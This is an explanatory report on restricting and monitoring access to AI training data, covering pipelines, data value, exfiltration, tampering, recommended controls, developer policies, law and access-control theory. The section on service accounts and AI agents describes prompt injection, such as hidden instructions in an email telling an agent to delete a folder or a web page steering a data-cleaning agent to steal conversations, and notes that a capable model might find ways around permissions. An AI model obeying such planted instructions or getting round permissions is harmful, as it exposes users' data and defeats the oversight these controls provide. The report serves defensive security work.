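# Restricting and monitoring access to AI training data

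## Training-data stores, pipelines and who can reach them

Training data is the data a developer uses to build an AI model, such as web pages, computer code, scanned papers, conversations with users, and questions and answers that paid experts write. Developers keep it in training-data stores, which are any systems that hold data for training, tuning or evaluating a model, including copies, caches and logs. A training-data pipeline is the chain of tools and jobs that collects, labels, cleans and stores the data and feeds it to training. Many people and programs can reach the data, and some of them could steal it, read parts they shouldn't see, or change it so that the resulting model is faulty. Restricting access means reducing the number of people and programs that can reach the data, and monitoring means continuously checking who can reach it and what they do with it.

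### One dataset from crawl to log

The best-documented pipelines belong to developers who publish their data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for nearly every stage of the pipeline. The institute released its data, but the stages are probably much the same at a company that keeps its data secret.

Developers start with data that someone else has already collected. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies public web pages and lets anyone download the result. Its latest crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or roughly 400 terabytes uncompressed, and is available as raw pages, metadata and plain text (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The institute took 104 such crawls, and where another project had already extracted the text, it used that project's version.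 *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a smaller open model whose developers relied more on suppliers, combining four public datasets and relying on the suppliers' own filtering. Anyone who can edit a supplier's files can therefore change what a model trains on without having an account at the developer, unless the developer checks the files against a known fingerprint.

Labelling gives more people and models access to the data. The institute also crawled 238 million PDFs, some of which contained private information. Human annotators identified which types of document were unfit for public circulation. A language model then read the first page of every document still in the set, a smaller model read the first 5,000 characters, and the resulting rules removed 4.9% of the set, nearly eight million documents. This filtering only keeps documents out of the next copy, so the earlier copy still contains them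 until somebody deletes it.

Commercial developers also buy labelling from contractors. A writer under the pseudonym Katya describes the work in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine. Mercor, a company that sells training data, hired her after a background check and had her install monitoring software on her computer. She joined a chat channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Other workers then reviewed these. Managers called the customer "the client" and never named it. On her next project she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users. The contractor sees a conversation like that on her screen, and the supplier and the developer each store it where their staff can read it.

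OpenAI's data platform held over 600 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) in 70,000 datasets and had more than 3,500 internal users, according to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026). By May 2026 it had grown to 1.5 exabytes, or 1,500 petabytes, and 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), an interview with the head of the platform. These figures cover the whole company, including business statistics, and neither source gives the share that feeds training. Copies multiplied when the platform ran short of capacity and the team moved 600 petabytes to a second cloud provider in about two months. During the switch, workloads ran on both clouds while engineers tracked which copy of each table was authoritative.

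AI agents now also work inside that platform. One answers employees' questions by finding the right tables and querying them. Xu and colleagues explain that it can open only what the employee asking can already open. It may still widen access in practice, because finding the right table among 70,000 used to take effort, and an employee with more permissions than she needs can now use them by typing a question. Another agent tests changes to the open-source tools that the platform runs on and installs them in the live system. ByteByteGo reports that this agent had done so for three to four months without human involvement or incidents. An agent that can change data-processing software can, in principle, also change any data that passes through it.

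Processing produces the most copies. For Olmo 3, filters for spam, length, language and the like cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion, and cutting out repeated passages left 9.7 billion, or 36.5 terabytes of text. Each step reads all of the previous version and writes a new one. The people who maintain the programs that do this can change the output. So can outsiders who get malicious code into a software library that the pipeline uses. *Development-time threats*, guidance from OWASP, an open community of security specialists, highlights this risk. It also points out that engineers usually test ordinary software on fake data, while training needs real data, so sensitive data sits in the same environment where people experiment.

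The institute drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) for training from a pool of 9.3 trillion, and a smaller mix of 157 billion for experiments. The web text averages about 4.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the experimental mix is about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Training jobs read these mixes, and researchers who run experiments on them can too. The finished model is also a partial copy of the training data, because an attacker can sometimes extract pieces of that data from it.

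Evaluating a model requires data that it was not trained on. The institute held back four benchmarks, or standard tests, so that its staff would not tune the model to them. Anyone who can add the answers to the training data can raise the score without improving the model, so RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends checking test datasets for tampering.

Logging comes last and gets the least attention. A job that crashes on a malformed document may write that document into an error log, and often more people can open the log than the data store. Logs of users' conversations and ratings from the finished product also become new training data. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with American and allied partners, recommends that organisations protect such feedback to the same standard as the original training data.

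### Size and value

Web text is the bulkiest material in the pipeline and the least worth stealing per byte, because anyone can download the raw pages. The developer adds the filtering and chooses the proportions in which sources are mixed. The size of the data also gives some protection, since copying 36.5 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes more than three days at full speed.

Exposing personal records mainly harms the people they describe. Some of these records enter the pipeline on purpose, like the conversations Katya rated, and others by accident, like the PDFs. One conversation of a few kilobytes can be enough to ruin someone's marriage, so the amount of data is a poor guide to the risk.

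Other training data is small in volume but expensive. Experts write example answers. Raters produce preference data by recording which of two answers is better. Specialists write rubrics, the lists of criteria for grading an answer. On 4 December 2026, platforms' median advertised pay for such work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs.

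Developers also buy tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI. Respondents said that tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, and rarely $20,000, and that contracts run to six or seven figures a quarter. The newsletter SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies selling training environments and says that a replica website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these websites.

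A thousand tasks at the usual prices cost between $200,000 and $2 million, and the prompts and graders would probably fit on a memory stick. The tasks lose value once a competitor has them. Barber and Denain found that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive tasks. Some developers build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A thief who takes the tasks gets a fair idea of what the next model is supposed to be good at. An alarm for unusually large transfers would catch someone copying the web text but not the tasks.

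### Identities, permissions and reach

Getting into a store involves two checks. Authentication confirms the requester's identity, for instance with a password and a hardware key. Authorisation determines whether that identity has permission for the requested operation. Each permission allows one kind of operation, such as reading, writing or deleting, on particular data. Assigning permissions individually is tedious in a company with thousands of staff, so administrators bundle them into roles that match jobs, such as "annotator" or "data engineer", and assign people to roles. When somebody changes teams, the administrator is supposed to change their role. If that does not happen, the old permissions remain in force as unused standing access.

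The nightly jobs in a pipeline typically run under a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. An AI agent may also run under a service account, or it may use the permissions of the employee it is helping, as OpenAI's data agent does. The rule of least privilege is that each person or program, including an AI agent, holds only the permissions its task requires. *Least privilege*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users".

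An account's reach is all the data it can get to, either directly or through other accounts, roles and stored credentials. This can be much larger than its list of permissions suggests. For example, suppose an engineer has no permission to read the preference data but can edit a cleaning job whose service account reads all of it. She can add one line to the job that copies the data to a folder she can open, so the preference data is within her reach.

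### Exfiltration, access abuse and tampering

OpenSSF's software-security glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) uses NIST's definition of the term, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". An outsider who finds a storage folder open to the internet and downloads the training tasks has exfiltrated them without abusing a permission, since he was never given one.

Access abuse means using a valid permission for a purpose other than the one the organisation granted it for. For example, a reviewer whose job is to rate users' conversations might search for her ex-husband's and read them. This harm is hard to spot because no data leaves the store and the log shows a permitted user opening a permitted file.

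Tampering is unauthorised change to data, including additions and deletions. An engineer who edits a grader so that it passes wrong answers can damage the next model without copying any data. If maintaining the grader is the engineer's job, they have probably also abused a permission. Someone who breaks into a supplier and makes the same edit has tampered without any valid permission.

A measure can stop one of these harms without affecting the others. Blocking every outgoing connection would stop the outsider's download, but the reviewer could still read the data and the engineer could still edit it.

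### Who is essential

OWASP reserves access to training data for people who work with it directly. This is stricter than the rule most organisations would accept, that only people who need data should have it, because "need" can cover nearly anyone with a plausible reason. Here, essential personnel are people who cannot do their current task without direct access to the data in question. This excludes people who needed the data only for a past task, who merely find access convenient, or who could work from totals or summaries. Qualifying for access to one dataset does not entitle someone to another.

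An engineer debugging a sudden jump in a model's error during training starts with charts, settings and machine logs, which she can read without access to the training text. If the problem traces to a particular batch of documents, she needs to read that batch until the search ends, but not the other several trillion tokens. She also doesn't need to edit the data. Reading and editing are separate permissions, and OWASP gives the example of engineers who must see training data but not alter it.

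A manager who wants access to training data for oversight usually doesn't qualify, because he can learn from reports and access logs whether the work is on schedule, whether quality is holding up and who has been opening what. If he has to judge specific disputed labels, he qualifies for access to those items only. Organisations probably find this refusal the most awkward, because the person asking outranks the person refusing.

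A contractor who sees one item at a time needs access only to the item on her screen. But at five minutes a conversation, she reads about a hundred in a working day and some 20,000 in a year, and a rule that limits access to what her work requires would allow all of them. Mercor says that about 30,000 people work on its platform alone each week. Permissions also don't protect material that contractors wrote themselves, because they already know what is in it.

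An automated job that removes duplicates has to read the whole dataset, because it finds copies by comparing documents with one another. The job isn't a person, so it can't be essential personnel, but least privilege still applies to it. It needs to read the old version and write the new one, and doesn't need to send data anywhere else. Limiting people's access is harder, because everyone who can edit the job's code or use its credentials can reach the whole dataset. It is quite possible that none of them needs to read any documents, so a dataset that dozens of people can reach could have no essential personnel.

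Whether an engineer passes the test also depends on the tools available. One who passes today could fail next year because a colleague has built a better debugging tool. OWASP recommends, where feasible, hardware that hides training data from model engineers even while the data is in use. OpenAI's head of data platform told VentureBeat that over 4,000 of about 5,000 employees use its data tools. This shows that access is useful to most of the company, but not how many employees would pass the test, because it is unknown how many could have done the same work from a summary or how many ever touch training data.

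Narrowing access slows debugging and adds time spent on requests, and monitoring needs people to read the alerts. Whether restricting and monitoring access to training data is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces exfiltration, access abuse and tampering. Much of the best evidence on this comes from hospitals, intelligence agencies and other holders of sensitive data.

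## The controls that official guidance and AI developers prescribe

Official guidance on protecting training data mostly lists controls, with a line or two on each. The controls are easier to understand in the order one person would encounter them, so this section follows an imaginary engineer at an AI developer who wants to know why the company's newest model apologises in nearly every answer. She suspects a batch of 3,000 conversations between users and an older model, which raters scored last month. The batch is part of a dataset of 40 million conversations. Charts and totals haven't shown whether she is right, so she asks to read the batch. Her employer, also imaginary, uses every control described below, which is probably more than any real company does.

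### Finding and classifying the data

Before anyone can decide on the engineer's request, the company has to know what the dataset contains and who is responsible for it. An inventory lists the location, contents and owner of each dataset. Classification then assigns each one a sensitivity level, which determines who may open it and how strongly the company protects it. NSA and its partner agencies recommend classification for this reason, and add that an AI system's output should generally have the same level as its input. If the engineer has a model summarise the conversations, the summary should therefore be as restricted as the originals, because it can repeat private details such as a divorce.

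Both measures help indirectly against exfiltration, access abuse and tampering, because the other controls depend on them. For example, a rule about sensitive data doesn't protect a dataset that nobody has marked as sensitive. The usual weakness is copies without labels. A pipeline that writes a new version at every step has to copy the label each time, and an error log that contains three conversations probably has no label. The agencies recommend recording the data's path through the system in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, which would also help the company find its copies. Staff can also mark so much data as secret that nobody takes the label seriously.

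### Deciding on the request

The engineer's role lets her read the charts and the public web text but not users' conversations. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of measures for protecting AI systems, includes role-based access as a way to reduce unauthorised access and misuse. Roles limit all three harms, because an account without the permission can't read, copy or edit the data. But a role applies to everyone in a job and to every task in it. If an administrator solved the engineer's problem by adding the conversations to her role, every model engineer could read all 40 million, permanently. Creating a new role for each exception would soon leave the company with more roles than anyone could check.

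Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made, using facts about the person, the data and the circumstances. A rule might let someone read rated conversations if she belongs to the team that trains on them, uses a company laptop and has an open ticket that names the batch. This rule allows access to the 3,000 conversations and excludes the rest, so it limits access abuse more tightly than a role does. But if the engineer can write her own ticket, the ticket requirement doesn't restrict her. Attribute-based control also makes it harder to tell in advance who can read a dataset, because access changes with tickets and laptops.

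The engineer logs in with a password and a hardware key before she can make the request. Multifactor login requires two different kinds of proof, so a thief who has only her password can't get in. It doesn't prevent misuse by the engineer herself. A code from her phone is weaker than a hardware key, because a thief can trick her into typing the code into a fake login page. The key checks the site's address and won't work on the fake page, but it doesn't help if malware on her laptop copies the token that keeps her logged in.

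Her request then goes to the dataset's owner, who must approve it before she gets access. The owner should ask whether she could do the task without reading the data, which is the test for essential personnel. Approval by a second person mainly addresses access abuse, since a reviewer who wants to read her ex-husband's conversations would have to give a colleague a made-up reason. It also hinders a thief who has taken over an account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public description of how the company manages severe risks, includes multi-party approval among the protections for its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

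Approval fails when the approver stops thinking about each request. Someone who gets thirty requests a day and has never refused one adds little except delay. Two people can also collude. Companies usually keep an emergency route for when the system is down and the approver is unavailable. Anyone who can declare an emergency can use that route, so somebody has to check each use the next morning.

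For changes to data, OWASP recommends dividing the work further, so that different people write, review and deploy changes to anything that shapes an AI agent's behaviour, such as datasets of human feedback and the reward functions that score a model's attempts. An engineer who edits a grader to pass wrong answers would then need a reviewer to approve the edit. The reviewer may still miss a subtle edit, particularly if they check only that the code runs.

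The owner gives the engineer permission to read the batch for eight hours. This is just-in-time access, a permission granted on request for a stated task and withdrawn automatically after a set time. It replaces standing access, so a thief who steals her credentials next month can't use them to open the conversations. It does little to prevent theft during the eight hours, because she could copy the whole batch in the first minute and still have the copy after the permission expires. The time limit tends to become a formality if the system renews permissions automatically or if people routinely ask for ninety days as a precaution.

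### Reading the data

The engineer opens the batch in a remote workspace on a separate part of the network instead of downloading it to her laptop. There she can reach the conversations, her analysis tools and little else. OWASP recommends separate areas for data from outside sources, application development, data engineering, training and data collected in operation. Each area can then have its own protections and list of users. RAND recommends isolating training environments partly to limit the damage from a compromised component, such as a malicious software library.

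Separation helps protect training data against tampering as well as theft. A common defence against poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to make a model misbehave, is to filter or distort the training set before use. OWASP notes that distortion has no effect on an attacker who can edit the data afterwards, and suggests doing this work in a trusted training environment, apart from the areas where most engineers experiment. Separation becomes less effective over time as people connect the areas, for example by opening a shared folder to meet a deadline and leaving it in place. It also can't prevent an engineer from photographing her screen.

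The conversations she sees are masked, meaning that software has replaced names, addresses and similar details with invented ones. She is only counting apologies, so the masked text works just as well. The NSA and its partners recommend masking where possible because it reduces the harm from a breach. It also limits abuse of access, since nobody can find a particular person in masked data by searching for their name.

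*SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, explains how several ways of hiding people's identities in data fail. Deleting or generalising identifying details leaves the data open to linkage attacks, in which someone combines it with another dataset to work out who is who. For example, a user who mentions that she is the only vet in a small town has identified herself without giving her name. Pseudonyms keep more of the data's structure, because each person has the same false name throughout. If the company keeps a lookup table to reverse them, that table needs strict protection, and the pseudonyms may still count as personal data in law.

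Masking gives almost no protection to training tasks that experts wrote. Their value is in the questions and graders, and engineers have to see those unmasked to debug them.

The files are also encrypted, and a separate service holds the keys. When the engineer opens a conversation, the storage system sends a decryption request to the key service, which checks her permission before decrypting the conversation. Someone who steals the disks can't read the files, and neither can a storage administrator who can copy every file but has no permission to use the keys. The separation doesn't protect against someone who administers both systems. NSA and its partners recommend AES-256, a standard method of encryption, for stored data. They also recommend protecting data in transit and during processing, and securely erasing drives before reusing or discarding them.

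Encryption doesn't limit what permitted readers do, or what a thief with the engineer's working login does, because the system decrypts the data for them. Keys also leak, often because somebody pastes one into a program to save time. RAND recommends dedicated software for storing the keys that programs use to reach other services. For data in use, both RAND and the agencies recommend secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer that keep data unreadable to the rest of the machine and to its administrator. Enclaves are the most promising way to let jobs process data that no staff member can see, but they don't help the engineer, who has to read the text.

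To detect tampering, the company stores a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. NSA and its partners also recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision digitally, which records who made each change. The hashes don't reveal tampering if the person who alters a file can also replace its hash. If the saboteur is the person who maintains the file, she will sign her own bad edit, and the hash and signature will both be valid. The engineer in this example has permission only to read the files and so can't edit them.

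Egress control limits where data may be sent from a protected environment, or how fast. The engineer's workspace can connect to the company's code repository and a few internal services, but not to email or the open web. This control only addresses exfiltration, and data can still leave through the permitted destinations. For example, she could save the conversations as a text file in the code repository and then download it to her laptop.

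Limits on transfer speed protect large datasets far better than small ones. If the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, copying the 36.5 terabytes of web text in the Olmo 3 pipeline would take over nine years. The 3,000 conversations, at a few kilobytes each, total about ten megabytes and would take 80 seconds. Such a cap suits model weights, which are large, but to protect a small set of expensive training tasks, the company has to restrict where data can be sent.

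### Monitoring reach and use

Continuous monitoring has to cover both who can access the data and who actually does. A company that only monitors who reads files won't notice that an administrator has opened a storage folder to the internet, at least until somebody downloads the contents.

Software monitors reach by regularly comparing the permissions in force with the ones the company has approved. It should raise an alert when somebody joins a role that can read conversations, a folder becomes public, a new copy of the dataset appears or a service account gains a permission. Indirect routes, such as being able to edit a cleaning job, are harder to detect because the software has to trace the connections between people, jobs, roles and stored credentials. It can trace only the connections it has data on, so it usually misses credentials in a forgotten script or on a supplier's computers.

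Monitoring use starts with a log of who opened which file, when and from which machine. The log mainly helps investigators find out afterwards what someone took or changed. It doesn't prevent misuse by itself, though people may behave better if they know about it. Investigators need detailed entries. An entry that an engineer "opened the conversations dataset" doesn't show whether she read a batch of conversations or searched for her neighbour. Shared accounts cause a similar problem, because the log then contains the account's name and not the person's.

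An administrator who abuses access may also be able to delete the evidence. RAND recommends backup storage in which nobody can alter log data. It also recommends keeping records of physical entry to computing facilities for 90 days. A company that kept them only that long would have no entry records for a theft it discovered four months later, so companies may want to keep logs of access to their most sensitive data for longer.

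Alerts are rules that pick out log entries for someone to review. The simplest use fixed limits, such as 500 conversations in an hour. Others compare a person's activity with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in the same job. OWASP gives changes to data outside office hours as an example of suspicious activity. Such changes are a weak signal at an AI developer, where people check on training runs at midnight, but they could be a strong one for a contractor who always works nine to five.

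Alerts can help against all three harms, but they work less well against access abuse because it looks like ordinary work in the log. A patient thief can stay under any fixed limit. Since real misuse is rare, most alerts will be false even if the system is fairly accurate, and the people who read them may stop paying attention.

Just-in-time access makes monitoring easier. Because the engineer has a ticket for 3,000 named conversations, the system can refuse access to everything else, and the monitoring team should ask her about repeated attempts to open other files. If she had standing access to all 40 million, the team would have to guess which of her searches were part of her job. OWASP suggests two thresholds for spotting poisoned samples, one for removing the worst and a lower one for asking a person to investigate. Access monitoring could also use two thresholds, with the system sending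 an engineer a question if she opens 1,000 conversations in an hour and ending her session if she opens 30,000.

A canary token is a planted link, file or credential with no legitimate use, so any use of it signals unauthorised access. The company might add a fake conversation to the dataset with a link to a page nobody has any reason to visit, or leave a fake database password in a folder. If someone opens the link or tries the password, the security team gets an alert. The team can take this alert more seriously than one about access at unusual hours, because it has few innocent explanations.

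Canary tokens mostly detect exfiltration and snooping, and they work only if the intruder triggers them. A thief who copies the dataset and never follows a planted link goes unnoticed. Many jobs in a training-data store open every file, so an alarm on reading a planted file would go off every night when the deduplication job runs. Planted links and passwords work better because they set off an alarm only when someone uses them, not when a job reads them. The company also has to keep the fake conversations out of the training mix, and the people who maintain the list of fakes know exactly what to avoid.

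### Removing access

The engineer's permission for the batch expires after eight hours, but her roles don't, and over several years in several teams she has probably collected more of them than she needs. In an access review, an organization checks who holds which permissions and removes those that aren't needed. Typically, each manager gets a list every few months and has to confirm or remove every entry. This reduces standing access, and therefore the damage that the engineer, or a thief with her credentials, could do.

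The manager has little reason to review the list carefully. He soon gets a complaint if he removes a permission that someone needs, but nothing happens for years if he leaves one that nobody needs, so it's tempting to confirm the entire list in a minute. The entries may also have names like "ds-pt-rw-03" that mean nothing to him. Reviews work better if the list shows when each person last used each permission and if unused permissions expire unless somebody objects. Even then, the list doesn't show what people can reach indirectly.

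When the engineer leaves the company, the personnel department records her last day, and the identity system disables her account and ends any open sessions. This covers only systems that use the company's login. She may also have an account on a labelling supplier's website, know the password of a service account or have created a cloud credential that still works after her own account is disabled. The company has to find these and replace the shared secrets. Contractors' access is harder to end on time because another company employs them. Unless the contract requires faster notice, a supplier may take a week to report that a rater has left, and the rater keeps her access until it does. None of these steps recovers data that someone copied before leaving.

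### Service accounts and AI agents

The company has to protect a service account differently from an employee's account because nobody is there to touch a hardware key or explain why the account needs a dataset. The deduplication job should get a credential that is issued when the job starts and expires when it ends, and the network should block any connection the job doesn't need. A second person should review changes to the job's code, because anyone who can edit the job can use its permissions.

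Programs behave regularly, which makes unusual access easier to spot. If an account that reads the dataset every night at two reads it from somebody's laptop at noon, something is wrong. The usual failures come from how people manage the accounts. A job crashes for lack of a permission, an engineer gives its account access to everything to get it running, and nobody goes back to narrow that access. There is also no departure date to prompt anyone to close the account, as there is with an employee's. It may keep running after everyone who knew its purpose has left, and a reviewer who doesn't know what it does will be afraid to turn it off.

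An AI agent needs the same limits and some more, because what it does depends on the text it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will process. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches someone's email and finds a message telling it to delete a project folder. An agent that cleans web data is particularly exposed, since strangers wrote nearly everything it reads. If it can also open the rated conversations and send data out, an attacker could in principle use a web page to make it steal them.

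Zhang and colleagues recommend logging what an agent retrieves, along with its source and a fingerprint, and checking whether text that should be plain data reads like a command. They did not test how well these measures work. Their advice covers only systems already in use and excludes attacks on training, so applying it to a data-cleaning agent is an extension, though a natural one. The check for commands will probably raise many false alarms on web text, which contains many recipes and assembly instructions.

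It is safer to limit what a successful prompt injection can achieve. An agent that reads web pages should have no access to conversations, and an agent that changes data should need a person's approval for anything that is hard to reverse. Each agent should have its own identity, even when it acts for an employee, so that the log distinguishes the employee's actions from the agent's. OWASP recommends keeping credentials out of configuration files that an agent can read. Approval has the same weakness for agents as for people, and the problem is worse because an agent can produce more requests in an hour than anyone can read.

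Sandboxes, which are closed environments for running code, limit the damage further. OpenAI has moved research jobs that run untrusted or model-written code into stronger sandboxes, SecurityWeek reported in August 2026. The company also redrew its network boundaries so that an intruder who takes over one job can't reach the internet or internal networks from it. It made these changes after its own tests indicated that an upcoming model might reach its "critical" level of hacking ability. Such a model might find ways around permissions that would stop an ordinary program, so it is sensible to assume that some permissions will fail.

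### Where the guidance agrees

Different organisations recommend largely the same controls. In RAND's lists, each control has an identifier whose first letters show which part of the system it belongs to, such as D for data, HT for people ("human talent") and CC for cloud computing.

| Control | Identifier in RAND's lists | Others that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Access according to clearance or sensitivity | D.ACA-1 | NSA |
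| Roles and least privilege | HT.ACA-1, CC.ACA-1, MT.ACG-2 | OWASP |
| Multifactor login | CC.ACA-2 | OpenAI, for model weights |
| Separate environments | MT.TES-2 | OWASP |
| Masking or pseudonyms | MT.PPT-1 | NSA |
| Encryption of stored data | D.DSSAC-1 | NSA, OWASP; OpenAI, for model weights |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | D.CSM-1 | OWASP, OpenAI |

The NSA and other American agencies issued *AI Data Security* with British, Australian and New Zealand agencies in May 2025, primarily for organisations that use AI in their work, including defence contractors and federal agencies. It covers three risks in detail: data from suppliers, maliciously altered data, and drift, which is a gradual change in the data a system receives. It is therefore more useful against tampering than against employees looking at data without permission. For example, the agencies suggest that anyone who buys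 a dataset should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised data.

RAND pays more attention to people. Its D.ACA-1 restricts sensitive data according to security clearance, while HT.ACA-1 restricts it to those who need it. A clearance is a judgement that someone is trustworthy in general, and a company could clear all of its engineers even if none of them needed to read users' conversations. Clearance levels also come from government, so a private developer would have to replace them with something like background checks. If a developer can manage only one of the two rules, HT.ACA-1 is probably the better choice, because it removes access from trustworthy people who don't need it and whose passwords might be stolen.

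OWASP gives the most specific advice on training data. It compares its advice with international security standards and notes where the standards fall short. ISO 27002, for example, calls for separating development, testing and live systems. This does little to protect training data, which sits in the development environment, so OWASP recommends dividing that environment further.

This agreement is evidence that experienced people consider the controls worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much theft or misuse the controls prevent. RAND gives a reason for every control, usually that it helps reduce the likelihood of some harm, but doesn't estimate by how much. The sources also draw on one another's work, so they will tend to agree even where all of them are wrong. The agencies refer readers to NIST's catalogue of controls, RAND matches many of its controls to threats on OWASP's lists, and OWASP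 refers to ISO standards.

Some controls need less proof than others. By design, permissions stop an account without access from opening a file, as long as the software works and there is no other route. Approvals, access reviews and alerts depend on busy people paying attention, and quite possibly achieve much less in practice than on paper. The lists also don't help with the choice a security team faces between spending next year's budget on masking and spending it on more people to read alerts.

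### Whether developers' policies cover training data

AI developers' published policies on severe risks deal mostly with model weights. In its general security programme, OpenAI names training data as a critical asset, alongside model weights and customer data. Its list of specific measures has four headings, two of which cover unreleased weights or parameters. The measures under those two include encryption, multifactor login, multi-party approval, detailed logging and regular review of who has access. The other two headings cover insiders and outside checks, and include screening and training staff, watching for unusual activity and restricting outgoing connections by default where models run. Some of this presumably protects training data as well, and OpenAI says that the list is incomplete. But the company does not specifically promise there that, for example, a second person must approve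 access to users' conversations.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard meant to stop people from illicitly obtaining model weights. The current version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is organised around industry recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach to containing models during research, monitoring them internally and preventing misuse after release.

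This focus fits the policies' purpose of preventing catastrophes. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, which could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI defines the risks in its framework as severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A leak of ten thousand people's conversations would be awful for them but would fall far below that threshold. Tampering with training data fits the policies' purpose better than such a leak does, because it could produce a dangerous model.

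Developers probably protect training data through their ordinary security programmes. OpenAI, for example, has outside auditors examine its programme under ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant checks whether a company's controls were well designed and worked as described over a period, usually several months. This is better evidence than a policy, but it doesn't show how many thefts the controls prevented. Companies generally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public can't check which datasets it covers.

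A developer cannot simply extend its protections for weights to training data. Weights are a small number of very large files that hardly anyone needs to open and nobody reads, whereas training data is spread over thousands of datasets, and staff have to read and edit some of it every day. Requiring two people to approve every access is a minor nuisance for weights, but for training data it could halt work, and staff would soon find a way around it.

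### What the law requires

The agencies' sheet and the RAND and OWASP lists are advice that a company can legally ignore, but a contract can make the advice binding. For example, a developer's contract can require a labelling supplier to use multifactor login and to report departing staff within a day.

Privacy law applies wherever training data contains personal information. Oualha lists the European Union's GDPR, the American health-privacy law HIPAA and China's personal-information law among the rules AI developers may face, and notes that fines can be substantial. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, giving pseudonyms and encryption as examples, but lets the company decide whether an engineer needs approval to read a given batch of data. Regulators and courts can be far more specific in orders against individual companies.

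A narrower and stricter US Justice Department rule took effect in April 2025. It limits deals that would give certain countries, including China and Russia, or people connected to them, access to large amounts of sensitive personal data about Americans. For health data, the threshold is more than 10,000 people. The rule bans selling them such data, but allows some employment, supplier and investment agreements if the company meets security requirements set by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It applies even if the company has encrypted the data or replaced the names. The rule could therefore apply to a developer that wanted raters in China to read Americans' conversations about their health, but would not apply to one that sent them purchased coding tasks.

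Laws written for advanced AI are mainly about the models. The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply by following its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI uses its framework as the public summary of what it does under the code, and describes the security part as adequate cybersecurity protection for the models that the Act covers. If it finds that it isn't following the code, it undertakes to draw up a plan to fix this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and OpenAI uses the same document for this purpose. The security practices that the California law requires developers to describe concern unreleased model weights. Anthropic (2026) calls its scaling policy voluntary, though parts of what a company does voluntarily may overlap with these legal duties.

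The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep models from breaking into other systems. The article doesn't mention controls on staff access to training data.

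The companies have since agreed to have minimum internal standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could include access to training data in its standards, but the reported terms don't require it to.

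Purchased tasks and graders usually contain no personal information, so privacy law does little to protect them. Trade-secret law instead gives developers a reason to restrict access. In the United States, a company can sue someone for stealing a trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A developer that let every employee and contractor open its most expensive training tasks might struggle to convince a court that it had taken such measures.

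## What theory says about restricting and monitoring access

Theory can show what follows from a given rate, such as how often thieves take over accounts, and it identifies a few things that permissions cannot do at all. Somebody has to measure those rates, so theory alone can't give a figure for how much theft or misuse a control prevents. Official guidance and the law don't give one either. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s, when researchers were working out how people who didn't trust each other could share a computer. It applies fairly directly to training data because it covers any files and any programs.

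### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes permissions as a table, now known as the access matrix. Each row is an identity that can act, such as a person's account or a running program, and each column is something to protect, such as a file. Each cell lists what that identity may do to that item, such as read it or write to it.

Most cells in the table are empty, so systems store it in pieces. An access control list is one column, stored with a file, and shows who may open that file, while a capability list is one row, stored with an identity, and shows what that identity may open. A company with only access control lists can quickly check who may read the preference data, but has to search every list to find out what a thief could open with one engineer's account.

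The table also needs rules for changing it. In Lampson's scheme, the owner of a file can give others permission to use it, but they can pass that permission on only if the owner attaches a "copy flag" to it.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), proposed eight principles for designing such systems. One is least privilege, which in the matrix means emptying every cell that a current task doesn't require. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. If a dataset leaks and 12 identities could read it rather than 400, investigators have only those 12 to examine.

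Another principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to expose the data. One example is requiring a second person to approve access.

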